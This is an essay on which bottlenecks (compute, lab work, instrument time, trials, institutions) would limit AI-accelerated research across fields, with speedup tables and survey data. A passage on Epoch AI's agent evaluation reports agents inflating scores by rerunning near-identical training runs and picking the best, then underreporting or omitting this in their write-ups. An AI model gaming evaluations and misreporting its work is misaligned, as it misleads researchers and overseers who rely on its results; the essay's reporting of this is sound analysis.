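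Even if an agent did as much work in a day as a person, total labour would be only 4.1 times as large as without agents. Software progress would then be 2.2 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, assuming no extra compute. The real effect is probably smaller, because agents often fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, using OpenAI's November figures, that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

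OpenAI also reports that its researchers are running more experiments. This fits Tadepalli's view that faster researchers want more testing, but it is weak evidence that experiment compute has grown, because they could be running many small experiments on the same number of chips. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) lists experiments among the outputs of research. Experiments are closer to an input to discovery, since a team could run twice as many without learning twice as much. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

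The agents also use chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. The growth formulas treat labour and compute as separate inputs, but once agents do much of the labour, a company has to divide its chips between running agents and running tests, and a shortage of chips can limit both.

### Agents working alone

Epoch AI used its InnovationEval evaluation to test whether agents can do a whole research project without people. The agent has to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published and that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

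Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to improve on. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither came close to the human result. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded improvements that came from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%.

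The excluded improvements came from repeating almost identical training runs and picking the best one. Results vary by chance, so the best of ten runs will on average look about one and a half standard deviations better than a typical run, even if the method does nothing. Both agents noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A researcher who relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

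Newer models did not fully match SDPO either, although the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore struggled to make a known idea work, as well as to come up with it.

More compute might have helped, but the agents used some of what they had on runs that could teach them almost nothing. Poor judgement seems to have limited them more than the number of experiments they could run. The result comes from one task and a small number of agents, and AI companies have since released stronger models. It also measures something different from the acceleration at Anthropic, where people choose the ideas and correct the agents' mistakes. With that help, systems that would fail if left alone can still speed up a company's research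 a great deal.

### Compute as a limit

If Cotra is right and software progress at Anthropic became 2.5 times as fast without any extra growth in experiment compute, thinking must be able to replace a fair amount of testing. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in Amdahl's law, extra thinking could at most have doubled the pace, so a 2.5-fold speedup would rule out that case. An elasticity of 0.71, which allows a speedup of up to 5.7 times, would still be possible, but AI would then have had to multiply labour by about 11 instead of 6, close to what Anthropic's staff report.

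If Tadepalli is right, the same measurement gives no information about the ceiling, because the formula predicts that multiplying labour and compute by the same factor speeds up progress by that factor, whatever the elasticity. Anthropic's research would have accelerated just as much even if thinking could not replace testing at all. According to Barlark, one Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". One would expect such a remark if experiments were becoming the binding limit, but it is only one remark.

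METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck in the next year applies to a company whose compute is growing quickly. It doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped, as the idea of a software intelligence explosion assumes. Using Greenblatt's formula, Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year. Without that growth, AI would have to make labour a further 2.5 times as productive every year to compensate.

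Comparing a monthly record of experiment compute with the benchmark scores would help considerably in deciding between the two readings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' and to let them monitor measures such as compute allocation. The evaluators could publish experiment compute as a multiple of its October 2025 level, without revealing how many chips the company has.

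## Which limit would be reached first, field by field

Heavy automation would end the shortage of thinking in both AI research and astronomy, but it would leave very different limits. An AI company that runs short of computing power can buy more chips, while an astronomer who wants to watch a star explode in our own galaxy has to wait until one does.

### Four things that stay scarce

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from an assumption close to heavy automation: machines do nearly all scientific work that needs only a computer, and do it better, faster and more cheaply than people. Reasoning would then be abundant, but four things would still be scarce:

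- Selection: deciding which questions and proposals deserve more work.
- Physical access: getting the samples, instruments and observing time to test them.
- Validation: working out which claims the results support, and how strongly.
- Institutional choice: deciding whether to act on a claim, keep funding the work or accept a risk, and who answers for that decision.

DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these down to 40. The programme picks six to make, but only two fit the instrument's schedule.

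Suppose each of the six has a 20% chance of surviving. Testing all six would give a 74% chance of finding at least one that works, while testing two would give 36%. To get back to 74% with two tests, the programme would have to choose candidates with a 49% chance each. Better selection could therefore make up for the missing instrument time, but only if it more than doubled each candidate's chance of surviving.

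DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to this list. Choosing between proposals and judging evidence are both forms of reasoning, so abundant reasoning should make them easy too. But some tasks need things that reasoning can't supply, such as measurements that nobody has made yet, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

The reply is convincing, but it shortens the list. If only measurements and authority stay scarce, then validation is mostly a matter of physical access, because researchers who can't support a claim usually need another experiment. Part of selection is predicting which experiment would reveal the most, which is reasoning that machines would do. The rest is deciding, for example, whether a cancer drug matters more than a better battery. That depends on what people value, so it belongs under institutional choice.

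The evidence that machines are bad at selecting research ideas comes from current models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a 2026 study of how scientists and AI judge research ideas, found that automated judges agreed only weakly with experts. A model trained on scientists' ratings did much better, which suggests that training can narrow the gap.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a more favorable example. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and an AI system called Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if two of the five drugs work, there is a 30% chance that both would be on the list of three by luck.

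Institutional choice may also take less time than its place on the list implies. DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent can't be accountable in the way an institution requires, so a person or organisation has to answer for important decisions. But they need not approve every experiment. A director could approve the budget and safety rules for a whole campaign, which would hardly slow the laboratory, whereas signing off 160 mixtures a day would slow it badly. DeBardeleben proposes a similar arrangement, in which low-risk experiments run automatically and a separate review decides what counts as evidence.

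### What scientists report

If thinking is taking less time and effort, scientists should already notice work piling up at the later stages. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. They surveyed 637 scientists and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, along with an inventory of specialised scientific models.

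About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually many frequent AI users. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that all the scientists worked in the United States or Britain.

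A growing backlog is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a laboratory tests ten ideas a month and its staff start to think of twelve, the backlog grows by two a month even though the laboratory is no slower. The quality of the extra ideas matters more, but the study didn't examine it. Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering.

Only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, though the share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. So the main constraint has changed for many scientists, but for most it isn't yet laboratory work.

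Checking AI output takes up some of the time it saves, but for now it still leaves a gain. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves 7 hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than 5 hours.

The effort needed to check a result depends on the field. A mathematician can run a proof through a program, while a biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it. Gamble reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. In physical fields, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment, so the study's two findings partly describe the same problem.

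### Five fields compared

The table gives a judgement about what would hold back each field first under heavy automation, and what would hold it back next if money or new rules removed that limit.

| Field | First binding limit | Next limit | Is either a hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | People's time to review and absorb proofs | The cost of searching for proofs | The first isn't. The second is for some questions |
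| AI research | Experiment compute | The duration of training runs, and of building chip factories | No, although the speed of light adds a little to each training step |
| Chemistry and materials | Capacity to make and measure samples | Slow processes and long durability tests | No |
| Medicine | Finding patients and running trials | Waiting for outcomes such as survival | The first isn't. The second nearly is |
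| Large-instrument physics and astronomy | Time on existing instruments | Building new ones | No, but a few questions have one beyond both |

In mathematics, the first limit depends on whether people have to understand each proof before anyone builds on it. If they do, the first limit is how fast they can read. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", with machines producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. If mathematicians agree to rely on any proof that a computer has checked, the first limit is the amount of search needed to find proofs. This is a hard limit for undecidable classes of problems. For most famous open problems, nobody knows how much search is needed until someone solves them.

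AI research is the least certain row in the table. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but the company's computing power is growing quickly. The table puts computing power for experiments first because it is the one scarce input that adding AI researchers doesn't increase. Even a company with unlimited chips would have to wait for its largest training runs to finish.

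In chemistry and materials science, the first limit is a shortage of laboratories that can make and measure samples quickly. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that robots have helped, but mostly with some kinds of chemistry. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that experimental validation is still costly and slow, and that the clearest AI breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data.

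With enough robots, chemists would next be limited by slow tests. Charging and discharging a battery 1,000 times takes 83 days at two hours per cycle, even if a thousand batteries are tested at once. Testing whether a paint lasts 20 years outdoors takes longer still. Engineers can age the paint faster with heat and strong light, but then they have to know that this damages it in the same way as ordinary weather. Medicine has the same difficulty with surrogate endpoints, though mistakes about paint usually do less harm.

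In medicine, recruitment and administration are the first limits because they take up so much of a drug's development time and better organisation could shorten them. The next limit is the wait for outcomes such as five-year survival, which is as close to a hard limit as any of the five fields gets in ordinary work.

### Telescopes and accelerators

Time on large instruments is scarce. Astronomers asked for about 78,000 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope for the year of observations that began in July 2025, roughly nine times what was available. A year has only 8,760 hours, so even perfect scheduling could not have met the demand.

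AI could easily make the queue longer. If it helped astronomers write three times as many good proposals, about one in 27 would succeed instead of one in nine. The telescope would probably be used for better targets, but it would not collect any more light. Google DeepMind expects the same pressure at other facilities, since many scientists already struggle to get time at the ones they need.

Astronomers don't have to queue for a telescope if a sky survey has already collected the data they need. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, for example, is designed to photograph the whole southern sky every few nights for ten years, and researchers can search the same images for asteroids, exploding stars or distant galaxies. AI should help most with archives like this, because one observation can serve thousands of studies. But astronomers still have to queue if they need a longer exposure or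 a different kind of measurement.

Particle physicists are similarly limited by the number of collisions. Halving the statistical error takes four times as many useful collisions, so a collider that has run for ten years at a steady rate has to run for another 30. CERN is upgrading the Large Hadron Collider to produce about ten times as many collisions over its lifetime as the original design, which would make statistical errors about 3.2 times smaller. The upgraded machine is due to start around 2030 and run into the early 2040s.

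Better analysis can save some of this time. If software recognised twice as many of the interesting collisions, physicists would gain as much as from running the collider twice as long. But if the software already recognises 40% of them, a better version could find at most 2.5 times as many.

Building another instrument takes too long to fit comfortably within most research careers. CERN's 2025 feasibility study describes a collider in a new 91-kilometre tunnel, whose first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Construction could begin in the early 2030s, and the first collisions would follow in the late 2040s. A more powerful proton collider in the same tunnel would not follow until the 2070s.

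Money could speed up parts of this. One tunnelling machine advancing 15 metres a day would need about 17 years to dig the ring, and eight would need about two. But crews have to sink the shafts before they can tunnel, and they can't install the magnets until the tunnel is ready. AI could shorten the design work and help plan construction. It might also find a better kind of accelerator, which would save far more time than digging faster, but engineers would still have to build and test a prototype.

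Some discoveries depend on rare natural events. Astronomers estimate that a massive star collapses and explodes in our galaxy roughly twice a century. Physicists could learn a great deal from the next one using particle detectors built since the 1980s, but at that rate there is an 82% chance that none will occur in any given decade. Astronomers see far more of these explosions in other galaxies, but those are usually too distant for the detectors to pick up their particles.

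A few questions in cosmology have a true hard limit. Cosmologists study the early universe by measuring faint ripples in the temperature of its oldest light. They sort the ripples by size, using a number ℓ that is small for ripples spread across the whole sky and large for fine detail. For each ℓ, the sky provides only 2ℓ + 1 independent samples, so the relative error in the ripples' average strength is at least

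√(2 / (2ℓ + 1))

The minimum uncertainty in the cosmic microwave background's temperature power spectrum is about 3% at multipole ℓ = 1,000, but 63% at ℓ = 2, which corresponds to much larger patches of sky. No telescope can improve on these figures, because we can see only one universe from only one place. Physicists call this limit cosmic variance. They can also learn about the early universe from the light's polarisation or the positions of galaxies, but those samples are limited too.

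### The same gain in thinking

The table assumes that thinking becomes 100 times faster in all five fields. The second column is a rough guess at the share of time spent on tests, construction and waiting. For medicine, 80% is plausible because preclinical testing, trials and approval take 11.5 of the 16 years of drug development, and much of the remainder is bench work. The third column applies Amdahl's law with the physical work unchanged. The last column assumes that better choices also halve the physical work.

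| Field | Physical share | Speedup from faster thinking | Speedup if physical work also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1% | 50 | 67 |
| AI research | 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Chemistry and materials | 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Medicine | 80% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Large-instrument physics | 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In medicine, making thinking 100 times faster would save less than a fifth of the time. Also avoiding half of the physical work would double that speedup. An AI that detected early that a drug would fail, or found a way to learn as much from one trial as from two, would therefore speed up medicine far more than one that only thought faster. In mathematics, faster thinking would help far more than avoiding physical work.

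The figure for mathematics depends heavily on the guess of 1%. If people had to spend 10% of the old time reading and discussing each result, the speedup would be 9 instead of 50.

The table also assumes that AI speeds up all the thinking. Blekhman considers a narrower case, in which AI makes only literature review and hypothesis generation 100 times faster. If these take 5% of a project, the whole project gets less than 5% shorter. Much of the disappointment with AI in biology may come from tools that cover only a small part of the work.

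Economists at Anthropic made a more careful estimate in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which draws on about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. The study combined these sessions with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). In the model, AI's current abilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would raise it by at most 15 to 16 times.

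The economists describe these as scenarios rather than forecasts. Even so, the upper figure is low for two fields that involve so little laboratory work. Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 16 if only about 6% of the work stays at its old speed.

### Forecasts for science as a whole

Combining the fields into one number requires another assumption, about what counts as progress. Suppose the five fields are equally important and each speeds up as in the third column. If progress means the total number of results, the average speedup is about 11, and science would make 112 years of progress in a decade, with almost all of the increase in mathematics. If progress instead means finishing projects that today need equal time from each field, one after another, the speedup is only 1.8, and science would make 18 years of progress in a decade. A new medical scanner, for example,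 might need new mathematics, software, materials, detectors and finally trials.

Both figures come from the same five speedups, so people can agree on the speedup in every field and still disagree by a factor of six about the speedup of science as a whole.

#### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI's contribution matches that of people, total effort would grow far faster than it does now. The paper expects the growth in AI effort to outweigh both diminishing returns and the need for physical experiments.

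Diminishing returns alone do not rule this out, at least in a growth model where research consists only of thinking. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much thinking can reduce the need for experiments, or speed up the building of laboratories and robots to run them. Amodei's forecast for biology is similar in size and relies on a similar assumption, though he is more explicit about latency.

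#### What working scientists expect

Scientists who use AI expect a much smaller effect. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed about 250 academics enrolled in a free research plan for OpenAI's ChatGPT. They asked them to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Nearly all expected AI to bring it forward. About half expected it three to six years sooner (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026).

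Cutting three to six years from a ten-year project would make it 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. These guesses may be too high, because they come from people who had signed up to use AI. They could also be too low, because the scientists may have been imagining today's tools rather than machines that do nearly all the thinking. Respondents said that AI already made them almost twice as fast at research tasks, though about 45% said that time spent checking and correcting it limited its value.

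#### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI might slow scientific progress further. They think the growing number of papers may be part of the reason progress has already slowed. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number rises, they fall back on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas.

Suppose the 1,000 scientists in a field each read 100 new papers a year. If the field publishes 2,000 papers a year, each gets 50 readers on average. If AI raises the number to 20,000, each gets five, so hardly anyone would see an important paper among them.

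Narayanan and Kapoor also report that errors in the use of machine learning have affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and that reviewers rarely check the code behind a paper. AI makes it easier to write code without understanding it.

Their third argument is that a machine good at adding corrections to theories might lead scientists to keep a wrong theory for longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions very well, because they added a small correction to their model whenever it went wrong. In one experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits learned to predict orbits accurately without discovering the law of gravity.

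The evidence since then is mixed. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, as Narayanan and Kapoor feared. But most also said it had made research agendas broader and more ambitious. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had worked on for decades, so its contribution there goes beyond producing more papers.

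A commenter on the essay makes the more basic objection that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss language models like those of July 2025, while people who predict a century of progress mean much more capable machines. Under heavy automation, machines could read all 20,000 papers, rerun the code and report which ones hold up. Human readers' attention would then limit what people understand, but it would no longer have to delay the next experiment.

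#### A position between the two

In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so determine how fast it has its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

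The argument is about society in general, but it also fits the comparison of fields. Mathematics, where answers can be checked, has sped up first. In most other sciences, someone has to decide what to measure and whether the result means what it seems to. If AI stays weak at such judgements, those fields won't be heavily automated, and the shortage of thinking will last longer there than this comparison assumes.

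#### Where the forecasts part

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a very large amount of thinking will make it possible to get around physical limits. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat human attention and understanding as the binding limit, so more output makes the problem worse. The position from November is that organisations would be the first limit reached, though they can change slowly.

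The two sceptical positions would be much weaker if institutions let machines read, check and build on one another's work. This change would help most in mathematics and AI research. Drug trials would still need patients and years of follow-up, so someone could reject all of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments and still expect much less than a century of medical progress in a decade.
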